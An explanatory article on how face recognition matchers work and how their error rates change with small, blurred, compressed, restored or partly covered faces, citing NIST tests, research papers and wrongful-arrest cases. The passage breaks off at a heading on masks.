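# Face recognition on small, obscured and group photographs: accuracy, false matches and re-identification

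## How a face matcher compares two photographs

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to estimate whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock for their owner, border gates to compare a traveller with a passport portrait, and police to search millions of mugshots for a match to a security camera still. Almost all current systems use deep neural networks, and they are very accurate on portraits taken in good conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests. In results covered in Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, even the algorithm ranked 112th among more than 350 missed only about 1.1% of same-person pairs of border photographs, at a setting that accepts one in a million pairs of photographs of different people.

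### From photograph to embedding

A matcher first detects faces by marking the part of the image that contains each one. Any face it misses is not compared. It then aligns each detected face by locating a few landmarks, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It rotates, shifts and scales the picture until those points sit in standard positions, then cuts out a square of fixed size. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), one of the most widely used methods in the field, used five landmarks and a square of 112 by 112 pixels, which is now a common size. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) ran three open-source matchers, all of which took aligned crops of that size. A face only 28 pixels wide therefore has to be enlarged to four times its width, which adds pixels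 but no detail beyond what the camera recorded.

A neural network then converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in both of these studies) that vendors and police forces often call a template. Only the position of the whole list relative to other lists carries information, and no single number corresponds to a simple feature such as the distance between the eyes. Each embedding is like an arrow from the centre of a 512-dimensional sphere to its surface. The software scales every arrow to the same length, so two faces can differ only in the direction of their arrows.

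The program compares two photographs by calculating a similarity score, the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Most pairs of photographs of different people score near 0. For one recent network, *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports a median score of about 0.001 for such pairs, with only one in a thousand scoring above 0.15.

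### Training with a margin

Training produces this arrangement of embeddings. Deng and colleagues trained on labelled collections, one of them with 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. During training, the network has an extra layer that holds one arrow for each person in the collection, which serves as that person's centre. For every photograph, the program measures the angle between its embedding and every centre, then turns the angles into shares that add up to one. The nearest centre gets the largest share. The loss is a penalty that grows as the right person's share shrinks, and training gradually adjusts the network and the centres to reduce it.

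With an ordinary loss of this type, the penalty nearly vanishes once a photograph lies clearly closer to its own centre than to any other. That is enough for sorting photographs among 85,000 known people. It is not enough for comparing people the network has never met, whose photographs need tight clusters with empty space between them. ArcFace therefore adds a fixed angle, the margin, to the angle between a photograph and its own centre before it computes the share:

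share = e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ]

Here θ is the angle to the correct centre, each θⱼ is the angle to one of the other centres, s is a scaling factor of 64, and m is the margin, 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees. The loss is the negative logarithm of the share, averaged over photographs.

Suppose a photograph's arrow lies 40 degrees from the correct person's centre and 60 degrees from the nearest other person's. Without the margin, the correct centre is already nearer, so the penalty is close to zero. With the margin, the 40 degrees count as 69, so the wrong centre counts as nearer and the penalty is large. Training can reduce the penalty only by turning the arrow further towards the correct centre and away from the other. Over millions of photographs, this groups each person's pictures more closely and separates them from other people's.

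Deng and colleagues measured how much the margin pulls one person's photographs together and pushes different people apart. On their training photographs, it cut the average angle between a picture and its person's centre from 50 to 38 degrees, and widened the average gap between a person and their nearest neighbour from 59 to 66 degrees. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test set of web photographs, the angle to the centre fell from 34 to 28 degrees, but the gap between neighbours grew by only one degree. The tighter grouping therefore carried over to new faces better than the wider separation did. They also found that differences in pose and age still spread one person's photographs over wider angles.

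Once training ends, developers discard the layer of centres and keep the rest of the network. It can then produce an embedding for anyone.

### Choosing a threshold

The system reports a match when a score is at or above a threshold that someone has set. In *Face Recognition* (2026), NIST's Patrick Grother describes setting the threshold as the owner's way of putting a policy into effect. The usual method is to choose a tolerable rate of false matches, compare many pairs of photographs of different people, and find the score that only that share of pairs reaches. For the network that Dai and colleagues studied, a false match rate of one in 10,000 required a threshold of about 0.20. A rate of one in a million required 0.34 or 0.53, depending on whether the test photographs included people from the network's training collection.

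These scores are meaningful only within the algorithm that produced them. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. A 2025 product from Paravision scored the pair at 0.4118, which is a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high with that algorithm. A 2014 product from NEC gave a higher score, 0.562, but failed to match the photographs because about one in 500 pairs of different people score that high with it. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia scored the same pair at 6803.72.

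### Verifying, searching and grouping

One-to-one verification checks whether two photographs show the same person. An everyday example is unlocking a phone, where the owner has usually agreed to the comparison.

One-to-many search compares a probe, the photograph of an unknown person, with every entry in a gallery of "known" people, who are not always named. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a gallery consists of embeddings plus whatever information the operator has attached to each photograph. That may be a name, but Grother's examples also include "unknown seen London" with a date, and the third face in a picture of a royal wedding. A search can therefore link a face to a place or an event without producing a name.

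When the system acts on its own, as at an aircraft gate, a search returns only people who score at or above the threshold. Investigators more often receive a ranked list of the most similar faces, and a human reviewer makes the decision. In one of Grother's examples, the reviewer sees eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016, but a threshold of 3.0 would leave only the top one. A list without a threshold always contains somebody, even when the person in the probe has no photograph in the gallery.

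A program can group photographs by person without reference photographs of known people. It compares the photographs in a collection with one another, links the pairs that score above a threshold and treats each linked set as one person. Photo software can use this method to collect pictures of the same face into an album. If photograph A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same group even if A and C do not match. Dai and colleagues, who used this procedure to find duplicate identities, warn that a threshold within the range of scores ordinarily produced by pairs of strangers can merge the linked photographs into one giant group.

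### Naming the errors

Every error rate is a fraction, and most confusion about error rates comes from losing track of the denominator. The definitions below, except the last, follow NIST and the international standard it uses. A comparison is mated if both photographs show the same person, and a search is mated if the person being searched for is in the gallery. Otherwise, the comparison or search is non-mated.

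| Rate | Out of all … | … the share in which |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | comparisons of two different people | the score is at or above the threshold |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | comparisons of one person's photographs | the score is below the threshold |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | searches for people absent from the gallery | anyone at all scores at or above the threshold |
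| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | searches for people present in the gallery | the right person does not come back at or above the threshold |
| Rank-one error rate | searches for people present in the gallery | a wrong person comes first |

The false match rate (FMR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) can differ greatly for the same algorithm and threshold. Searching a gallery of a million photographs creates a million chances of a false match, so FPIR generally rises with gallery size while FMR does not change.

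A rank-one error occurs when a wrong person scores higher than the right one, however high or low the scores are, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Ranking the right person first is also a less demanding test than scoring them above a threshold. NIST (2019) found that in at least 5% of images, the right person often came first with a score too low to distinguish from a false match.

Researchers use "false positive" for several of these quantities. NIST applies it to both FMR and FPIR. Bhatta and colleagues report a "false positive identification rate" that is actually rank-one error, since every person they searched for was in the gallery. Deng and colleagues use "FAR" (false accept rate) where the standard uses FMR. A "false positive rate of 1%" may therefore mean that a system wrongly matches one in a hundred pairs of strangers, one in a hundred people who are absent from the gallery,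 or one in a hundred people who are in it. These rates describe systems of very different quality.

### A worked example

Suppose a vendor's matcher gives scores from 0 to 1, and a tester runs ten mated comparisons (two photographs of the same person) and ten non-mated comparisons (photographs of two different people). The numbers are invented, and the matcher is much less accurate than a modern one so that errors show up in a small sample.

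Mated scores: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.79.

Non-mated scores: 0.93, 0.89, 0.86, 0.80, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52, 0.41.

| Threshold | Mated scores below it | FNMR | Non-mated scores at or above it | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88, 0.79 | 20% | 0.93 | 10% |
| 0.85 | 0.79 | 10% | 0.93, 0.89, 0.86 | 30% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 recovers one missed match but adds two false ones. Raising it to 0.94 would remove every false match in the sample, but FNMR would rise to 40%. As long as the two sets of scores overlap, no threshold brings both errors to zero, so the owner has to choose which error to prefer. A better matcher or better photographs can shrink the overlap.

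In this sample of twenty, one mated pair and one non-mated pair scored 0.93, so half the pairs with that score show the same person. If the tester had run a hundred non-mated comparisons with the same spread of scores, ten of them would have scored 0.93, compared with one mated pair. The chance that a pair with that score showed the same person would then be one in eleven, even with the same matcher. That chance depends on how often each kind of pair produces the score, a comparison that statisticians express as a likelihood ratio, and on how many pairs of each kind there were to begin with.

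Dai and colleagues found a real example of this when they searched a training collection of two million for people from a test set. Human reviewers confirmed seven of the nine proposed matches they could judge in the 0.80 to 1.00 cosine range, and seven of nine in the 0.60 to 0.65 range. Higher scores were therefore no more reliable here, but the samples are tiny, and mislabelled web photographs may account for some of the failures.

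Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 after a database search returned him as a 93% match for a man accused of trying to lure a child, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). Dillon's lawyers point out in the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) that a 93% score does not mean a 93% probability that the candidate is the suspect. The probe image came from grainy surveillance footage, and by 2022 the database held more than 38.5 million images.

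### Two kinds of harm

A correct match exposes the person sought, who benefits from a false non-match if they do not want to be found. Police use face matching to find suspects, but the same calculation works on a demonstrator, a patient outside a clinic or a stranger in someone else's holiday picture, and public face search engines such as PimEyes offer it to anyone. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched the gallery with ten algorithms. Searches using photographs from as late as 2021, and one from 2014 in full profile, still returned the portrait in first place with a high score.

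A false match exposes or accuses the wrong person. In a police search, that person is usually someone innocent in the gallery who resembles the culprit. In a shop that scans customers against a list of suspected thieves, it is the customer. NIST gives the example of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, where the US Federal Trade Commission reported thousands of false-positive matches.

Lowering the threshold gives the owner of a system fewer missed matches but more false ones. For the people in the photographs, correct and false matches are both harms. In the worked example, the lower threshold raised correct matches from eight to nine and false matches from one to three, so both harms increased.

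Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant and, according to the complaint, had never been to the town. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond; prosecutors later dropped the charges. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the sheriff's office that runs the database answered the suit by arguing that a face match alone cannot establish probable cause. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky took the same view in November 2026. The judge refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against a detective, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Police had jailed Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the case after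 he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque.

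## Small, blurred and compressed faces

Passport and border photographs show a large, sharp face, but a still from a security camera may show one only 30 pixels wide, blurred by movement and compressed for storage. Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, put the typical surveillance face at between 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels. Matchers make many more errors on such faces. Which errors they make depends on the photographs the face is compared with and on whether the system applies a threshold. One experiment found more wrong matches as images got worse and another found fewer. These results seem to contradict each other, but the experiments differ mainly in the threshold.

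### What a small face has lost

A standard face crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 12,544 pixels, while a face 30 pixels wide and 30 high has 900. Shrinking a picture replaces each patch of neighbouring pixels with roughly their average. A distant camera has much the same effect, because each point on its sensor collects light from a larger patch of skin. Suppose four pixels at the edge of an eyelid have brightnesses of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Their average is 25, the same as for four pixels of uniform skin at 25, or any other four that add up to 100. If only the average is kept, it is impossible to determine from that pixel alone whether it came from an eyelid or a cheek.

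Enlarging a small face to the network's input size fills the gaps with blends of the pixels on either side, so it cannot restore lost details such as the eyelid. It is still worth doing because it moves the eyes and mouth to the positions the network was built for. The network can then use the information that remains, such as the outline of the face, its rough proportions and the broad pattern of light and dark.

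Small faces are also harder to align. In *GaitFace* (2026), Komaty, Luevano and colleagues filmed people from 100 metres away with an ordinary lens. The average face measured 18 by 22 pixels, with the pupils four pixels apart, so misplacing an eye by one pixel meant an error of a quarter of the distance between the eyes. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues at the Swiss research institute Idiap used TinyFace, a test collection of faces that were already small when the camera recorded them. Switching to a better aligner, with the same network, raised the share of searches that ranked the right person first from 54% to 60%.

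Blur is another kind of averaging, but it leaves the number of pixels unchanged. A badly blurred face can be 200 pixels wide yet contain no more detail than a sharp face 30 pixels wide. Compression saves space by storing fine variations coarsely or dropping them, and severe compression adds blocks and edges that were not on the face. *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) compressed 2,638 frontal portraits to about a kilobyte each and compared them with 11,128 photographs. Compression generally made recognition worse.

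Pixel count is a poor guide to how much detail a compressed image of a face retains. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) tests faces from 64 to 224 pixels wide at fixed file sizes. In a 1,024-byte file, a square 64-pixel face gets two bits per pixel, while a 224-pixel face gets about a sixth of a bit. Looking at an image is also an unreliable way to judge whether software can recognise the face. According to *TransFIRA+* (2026), modern networks can still recognise many badly degraded frames in BRIAR, a US intelligence research agency's collection of long-range video.

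### A poor probe against sharp photographs

Bhatta and colleagues tested what happens when police compare a poor image (the probe) with a database of good ones (the gallery). They used mugshots from a large collection called MORPH, with each person's latest picture as the probe and the older ones in the gallery. They blurred the probes in five steps, or shrank them from 224 pixels to 84, 56, 42 and 28. For every probe, they recorded the highest similarity score against the same person's photographs and the highest against anybody else's.

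With all three matchers, the same-person scores fell as the probes got worse, while the highest wrong-person scores barely changed, so a stranger more often outscored the right person. At the strongest blur, the ArcFace matcher ranked a wrong person first in more than 1% of searches for women. With probes of 28 by 28 pixels, it did so in more than 10%. Error rates were lower for men. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the faces were already aligned. A working system might not have detected a 28-pixel face at all.

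Everyone searched for was in the gallery and the searches used no threshold, so every search returned a top match, either the right person or a wrong one.

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, set the threshold that the software's developers recommend. They used computer-generated faces so they could change one property of an image at a time: brightness, contrast, motion blur, pose or resolution. The gallery held 167 faces. Of the 167 probes, 83 showed someone in the gallery and 84 showed someone who wasn't. They repeated the procedure 256 times with new samples.

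False positives were most common when the probe images were close to full quality, and became rarer as the images deteriorated. Misses became more common, especially with blur and low resolution. The highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate.

Cuellar and colleagues count a false positive when the system returns anyone for a person who is not in the gallery, or the wrong person for someone who is. They divide this count by the total of false positives and correct non-matches. Their false positive rate therefore differs from the FPIR defined earlier because it mixes searches that FPIR keeps separate, and it is probably closer to a false match rate. Their false negative rate is the share of people in the gallery whom the system fails to return.

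The same change in scores could explain both experiments. In an invented example, a probe scores 0.70 against the right person's photograph and 0.30 against the most similar stranger's, and the system has a threshold of 0.40. After the probe is blurred, the right photograph scores 0.25 and the stranger's 0.28. The system now returns nobody, which is a miss. Without the threshold, it would rank the stranger first. Investigators usually work from ranked lists, so Bhatta and colleagues' result is more relevant to them. An operator who lowers the threshold to recover missed matches also raises the risk of returning a stranger.

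The fall in false positives warrants caution. It does not hold for every kind of damage, because low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many false positives. Cuellar and colleagues also set their face generator to stay fairly close to an average face, which reduces variety and may have made strangers in the sharp images look more alike than real strangers do. With a gallery of 167, a bad probe also has few chances of being matched to a lookalike.

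The false match rate nevertheless falls similarly on real photographs. Luevano and colleagues set a threshold on one collection and applied it to another, shrinking the probes in steps. For a compact network trained on sharp pictures, the false match rate, averaged across the test's four groups of people, was about 0.36% at full resolution, 0.37% at 56 pixels and 0.15% at 28 pixels. At 14 and 7 pixels, every version of the network missed more than 90% of same-person pairs.

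Cuellar and colleagues conclude from their curves that false positives are most likely when the picture looks good, which is also when an investigator has the least reason to doubt the match.

### Two poor photographs

A threshold gives this protection only if the gallery is sharp. When both photographs are bad, strangers can look alike to the matcher.

*Probabilistic Face Embeddings* (Shi and Jain, 2019) showed this on an earlier generation of networks. Shi and Jain took one good picture of each person in Labeled Faces in the Wild and damaged it step by step with blur, noise or a covering patch. As the damage increased, a picture's score against its undamaged original fell towards 0, while scores between damaged pictures of different people rose towards 1, the highest possible. The same pattern appeared in a collection of real photographs and video frames, where the highest-scoring different-person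 pairs consisted entirely of poor images and most of the lowest-scoring same-person pairs combined a good image with a poor one.

In the extreme case, two identical grey squares produce the same embedding and score exactly 1, although neither contains a face. A high score means that two images have similar embeddings, and the model produces an embedding even for an image with no usable features.

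Two years later, Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), a team at Amazon and not the one behind ArcFace, reported in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* that the embeddings of ruined photographs of different people gather in one place, rather than scattering along the borders between each person's cluster and its neighbours. The team damaged a tenth of a sample of 10,000 faces and used a program to group the whole sample by embedding. One group was more than a hundred times larger than any other, and it mixed blurred, tiny, badly lit and partly covered faces that did not resemble one another. Adding sunglasses to a blurred face can only push its embedding further towards this group.

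The team found a similar cluster among naturally unrecognisable faces that a detector had picked out of ordinary pictures, and in networks with different training methods and designs. Faces in the cluster were about as close together as several good photographs of one person. In effect, the network treats all unrecognisable faces as one extra person. It wasn't trained to do this, since the training collections contained mostly recognisable faces. The team guesses that it happens because telling faces apart depends on fine differences, and severe damage takes an image outside the range in which the network can use them.

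The cluster explains both halves of Shi and Jain's result. A ruined photograph moves away from good pictures of the same person and towards all other ruined photographs, so it stops matching the former and matches the latter instead. Many faces in real collections are close to the cluster. When Chai and colleagues plotted the distance of TinyFace images from it, they found two peaks, one of them made up of faces right beside the cluster.

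*AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) tested one network on IJB-S, a collection of surveillance video, with a threshold that gave false results for 1% of people who were not in the gallery. The network found 58% of the people who were in the gallery when it held one good photograph of each person, but 5% when the gallery was surveillance footage too. When poor images of different people score highly against each other, only a very high threshold can keep false matches down to 1%, and most true matches then fall below it. A system that kept a threshold chosen for sharp portraits would return those false matches.

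Face recognition can be slightly more accurate when both photographs are small than when only one is. Luevano and colleagues compared pairs in which they had shrunk one photograph with pairs in which they had shrunk both. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a network trained on sharp pictures got 85% of decisions right when both were small and 82% when only one was. On a test set where the two photographs were taken years apart, it did worse when both were small. Shrinking both photographs avoids the mismatch between sharp and blurred, but leaves less information for handling any other differences between them.

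### Faces from real cameras

Most of these experiments degraded good photographs digitally, but GaitFace gives a direct comparison with real optics. Komaty and colleagues enrolled 70 volunteers with a mobile phone, then photographed them outdoors from up to 100 metres away. Through a telephoto lens, the faces were about 210 by 250 pixels. Four current networks missed 0.4% to 1.8% of true matches at a threshold that gives a 1% false match rate on a standard collection.

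With an ordinary lens at ground level, the faces were only 18 by 22 pixels. The best networks matched about 80% of them, but only when the researchers combined 40 frames of video and enrolled each person with ten pictures. From a third-floor window, the networks did little better than guessing. At the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal, both rates were between 37% and 44%, compared with 50% for random guessing. LVFace, the largest network and the most accurate with the telephoto lens, was the least accurate of the four from the window.

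For someone who would rather not be identified, distance is therefore a weak protection. It depends on the lens, which a passer-by cannot judge.

Two other recent studies report results on difficult footage. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) tested its network on TinyFace and on SurvFace, a large set of faces from surveillance cameras. *Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used BRIAR, where the camera may be a kilometre away and air turbulence distorts and blurs the face. The table gives each study's best result, expressed as errors.

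| Collection | Comparison | Setting | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaitFace, telephoto lens (Komaty and colleagues) | outdoor photograph against phone pictures | threshold set for 1% FMR elsewhere | 0.4% of true matches missed |
| GaitFace, ordinary lens at ground level (Komaty and colleagues) | 40 video frames against phone pictures | threshold set for 1% FMR elsewhere | about 20% missed |
| TinyFace (Babnik and colleagues) | search with a small face | no threshold | wrong person first in 27% |
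| BRIAR (Guo and colleagues) | search with long-range video | 1% FPIR | 50% of people missed |
| SurvFace (Babnik and colleagues) | one surveillance face against another | 1% FMR | 84% missed |

A false match rate of 1% is also very high, and would produce about 10,000 false matches in a search of a million photographs. At a stricter setting, the systems in the last two rows would miss even more people.

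### Training for poor photographs

AdaFace is the best-known attempt to make the network itself better at recognising faces in poor images. Training collections include some faces that nobody could recognise, and ordinary training treats them as difficult examples. Since these faces offer no clue to identity, the network can reduce its penalty only by using something else, such as the colour of the clothes or the resolution of the picture. Kim and colleagues designed AdaFace to give more weight in training to difficult photographs that are sharp, and little weight to those that are poor.

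For this they needed a measure of quality, and they found one that costs almost nothing. Before the software scales every embedding to the same length, the arrows have different lengths, and better pictures tend to have longer ones. In a sample of 1,534 training images, the correlation between length and a standard score for image quality was 0.52. AdaFace turns the length into a quality number q:

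q = h × (length − average length) / standard deviation, limited to the range from −1 to 1

With h set to 0.33, an image has to be about three standard deviations from the average to reach either limit. The training formula described earlier for ArcFace used cos(θ + m) for the correct person, where θ is the angle between a photograph and that person's centre and m is the margin. AdaFace replaces this with

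cos(θ − m·q) − m·(q + 1)

where m is 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees. For the worst images q is −1 and the expression becomes cos(θ + m), the ArcFace margin. For an average image q is 0, which leaves cos θ − m, a fixed deduction that does not depend on the angle. For the best images it is cos(θ − m) − 2m.

These changes are meant to alter how strongly each photograph affects the network during training. Part of that effect is how fast the expression changes with cos θ. For a very poor image, this rate falls from 1.39 at an angle of 40 degrees to 0.99 at 80 degrees, so a poor photograph far from its centre counts for less. For a very good image, it rises from 0.46 to 0.85 over the same angles. The other part shrinks towards zero once the network assigns a photograph to the right person, as in ordinary training.

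AdaFace improved results on poor images, but the training collection appears to matter more in Kim and colleagues' own figures. When both methods were trained on an older collection of 85,000 people, AdaFace put the right person first in 65% of IJB-S searches against good photographs, and ArcFace in 57%. Training on a newer collection, with fewer pictures but 205,000 people, raised AdaFace to 70% and ArcFace to 69%. Bhatta and colleagues also tested AdaFace, and its scores fell in the same way as those of the other two matchers.

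FunFace, AdaFace's successor, combines the length of the arrow with a measure of how close a photograph is to its own person's centre compared with the nearest wrong one. On SurvFace, at a false match rate of 1%, it found 16% of true matches, up from 10%. On TinyFace it put the right person first in 73.3% of searches, up from 72.0%. Babnik and colleagues also damaged their training images in more ways than Kim and colleagues had, adding noise, masked patches and slight rotations. AdaFace reached 73.0% on TinyFace when they retrained it on images damaged in the same way, so most of the gain there came from the damaged images rather than the new formula.

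Labelled collections of naturally small faces are scarce, so an obvious way to get training material is to degrade sharp photographs. To check how well this works, Luevano and colleagues retrained a network small enough for a phone or camera, using four million pictures that they had shrunk and enlarged again. They then tested it on artificially small faces and on the naturally small ones in TinyFace.

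The training methods that worked best on artificial images did less well on the real ones in TinyFace. Training on faces shrunk to 28 pixels gave the best artificial-image results, but on TinyFace the network put the right person first in only 57% of searches, compared with 60% after training on sharp pictures alone. Milder shrinking, to 56 pixels, gave this network its best TinyFace result, 61%. Distillation, in which a network is given a damaged image and learns to reproduce the embedding of the sharp original, gave the largest gains on artificial faces but also fell behind on real ones. A larger network, trained on more pictures with no special treatment for small faces, beat all of these on TinyFace with 71%.

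Luevano and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how the images were degraded. Real cameras add lens blur, sensor noise and compression, but simply shrinking an image does not. The same objection applies to Bhatta and colleagues' 28-pixel probes and to Cuellar and colleagues' blurred synthetic faces. The direction of their results is credible, but their percentages may not hold for photographs from real cameras.

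### Restoring the face

Another response is to repair the photograph before comparing it. Restoration software is trained on clean faces paired with damaged copies, and then produces a sharp face from a new damaged one. The results can look convincing. But as with the eyelid, many sharp faces would shrink to the same small image, and the software produces one of them based on the faces it was trained on. Guo and colleagues note that assumptions such as smooth skin, symmetry and the usual positions of features can replace a person's real appearance.

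Developers of face-restoration methods acknowledge that restoration can change how a person looks. *HDRFace* (2026) reports that it can invent eye corners, tooth alignment and earrings, and that the true face can be ambiguous when the input is badly damaged. *IQPFR* (2025) states that no method preserves identity perfectly, so anyone who tries to recognise a person from a restored picture may be misled. The usual measures of success add to the risk because they reward closeness to the original pixels. A method can improve on those measures while distorting the person's identity, as *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out. The paper's method uses features from a recognition network to guide the restoration, and it outperformed rival upscaling methods on both picture quality and recognition.

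An upscaler that outperforms other upscalers may still give worse recognition than simple enlargement. Luevano and colleagues compared the two approaches on TinyFace, using an upscaler trained with a penalty for changing the embedding, to preserve identity. Their larger network ranked the right person first in 71% of searches when given the simply enlarged faces, but in 52% when the faces went through the upscaler first. Further training, together with an extra component that adapted the picture to the network, raised this to 65% at best. The upscaled faces looked plausible and resembled the right people, but they did not improve recognition.

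Guo and colleagues found a smaller effect from restoration on BRIAR, where turbulence degrades the images and each video provides many frames. Restoring every video before matching raised correct verifications from 62.6% to 63.5%, but it also raised the share of people missed in a search from 51.2% to 51.6%. They then added a filter to detect videos that were already clean. It let about 70% of those skip restoration and cut misses to 49.9%. Training the restorer and the matcher together raised correct verifications to 64.1% and did not change the miss rate. The average gain over matching without restoration was about one percentage point.

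The strongest evidence for restoration also comes from using it selectively. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) used a model to predict which searches had failed to put the right person first, and restored only those probes. Among 3,178 searches that had in fact failed, restoration moved the right person up the list in 877, or 28%, and to first place in 221. The model also flagged 292 successful searches by mistake, and restoration turned 31 of them into errors. Restoration corrected more searches than it spoiled, but most of the failed searches still failed, and restoring every probe would put many more successful searches at risk.

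Invented detail in a restored probe endangers people in the gallery because it can produce a high-scoring false match. A blurred probe tends to score low against a sharp gallery, so a threshold can reject it. Restoration makes the probe sharp, but the face it shows may belong to no real person, and it can score highly against anyone it resembles. A reviewer who sees only the restored version cannot tell which parts the camera recorded. People can also add false detail by hand. Cuellar and colleagues cite a documented case in which a police officer copied facial features from high-resolution pictures and pasted them onto a poor photograph of a suspect before searching a database.

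### Refusing the probe

The remaining option is to decline to search with a face that is too poor. This needs a score for how usable a face is, and a minimum below which the system stops. The unrecognisable cluster supplies one. Deng, Xiong and colleagues averaged the embeddings in it to find its centre, and defined recognisability as

1 − (similarity between the face and the centre of the cluster)

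A face at the centre scores 0, and a face at right angles to it scores 1. The minimum score is 0.60. In verification, the system can answer "unsure" if either photograph scores below the minimum. In a search, it returns nobody for a photograph below the minimum.

They tested this rule on pairs of single photographs from IJB-C, a mixed collection of web pictures and video frames. They kept the poor images in the test and counted every "unsure" as "different people" to limit the risk of false matches. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the share of true matches missed fell from 45% to 19%.

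Refusing to match ruined faces reduces missed matches because it allows the system to use a lower threshold. Without the rule, pairs of ruined faces from different people score so highly that the threshold has to be very strict to limit false matches, and it rejects many good pairs as well. The gain is smaller at a looser setting of one false match in a thousand, where misses fell only from 7.1% to 6.7%.

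The results depend on which quality score is used. FaceQnet, an earlier score, gave no improvement in the same test at any minimum the team tried. Babnik and colleagues compared two scores for discarding the worst images in another collection. Using CR-FIQA, which is built to predict how useful a face is for recognition, reduced misses among the remaining images, while using BRISQUE, a general measure of picture quality, increased them. A filter that checks only whether a picture looks sharp may therefore discard usable faces and keep useless ones. Babnik and colleagues also found that the length of the embedding, which AdaFace uses as a stand-in for quality, is an unreliable guide because faces with long embeddings varied widely in usefulness.

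A system can also take quality into account without a fixed cut-off. Shi and Jain had the network estimate, for each number in an embedding, both a value μ and an uncertainty σ. They then replaced the usual similarity score for two photographs with

score = −½ Σ [ (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) + log(σ₁² + σ₂²) ] − constant

The sum runs over all the numbers in the embedding. The first term lowers the score when the two images' values differ, but less so where the network is uncertain. The second term lowers the score as uncertainty grows. Two badly degraded images may therefore have nearly identical values and still score low, because their uncertainties are large. For video, Deng, Xiong and colleagues used recognisability as a weight, so that clear frames count more in the average than blurred ones. In a search at 1% FPIR, this reduced the share of people missed from 41% to 31% compared with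 giving every frame equal weight.

Bhatta and colleagues recommend that each operator measure how blur and resolution affect its own matcher and gallery, and set minimum standards for probes accordingly. A police search without a threshold ranks candidates for any probe, but with such a minimum it would return none for a 28-pixel face. Some usable probes would also go unsearched. The minimum would not prevent false matches between clear photographs, where Cuellar and colleagues found them to be most frequent.

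## Covered and cropped faces

A large, sharp face can still be hard to match if a mask, dark glasses, a hat, a hand, hair or the edge of the photograph hides part of it. Covering a face removes detail that would help to identify the person, and the covering itself becomes part of the crop that the network converts into an embedding. Unless the network was trained on enough people both with and without masks, a mask can affect the embedding as a facial feature would. Because a mask covers a large area, it can make the embeddings of two strangers in similar masks more alike, and those of masked and unmasked photographs of one person less alike.

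If only one photograph shows a covered face, similarity scores for the same person fall and the system misses more matches. If both do, scores for different people can rise, so that a threshold chosen for uncovered faces accepts more false matches. Blurred photographs follow a similar pattern, but a reviewer can see the blur, while a sharp picture of someone in sunglasses may look like good evidence.

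### Beards and hair

In real photographs, a shared feature such as a beard can make false matches more common. In *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023) measured how much of each picture facial hair took up in about 91,000 MORPH mugshots of white and Black men. For each group, they set a threshold that gave one false match in 10,000 pairs of strangers, then sorted the pairs by the men's facial hair. When both men had heavy beards, the false match rate rose to 9.5 in 10,000 for white men and 4.2 in 10,000 for Black men. When one man was clean-shaven and the other had a large beard, it fell to about 0.4 in 10,000 for white men and 0.3 in 10,000 for Black men.

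Having a beard in both photographs also helped the matcher to recognise the right person. Two photographs of the same white man scored 0.74 on average when he had a large beard in both, compared with 0.67 when he had a large beard in one and was clean-shaven in the other.

Hair that falls across the face has a slightly different effect, lowering same-person scores without making strangers look more alike. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) compared photographs of white women in which hair filled less than 25% of the image with others in which it filled more than 50%. Pairs with different amounts of hair scored lower, whether they showed one woman or two. When both photographs had a lot of hair, strangers scored about the same as when both had little, but same-person pairs scored lower.

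### Masks in the NIST tests

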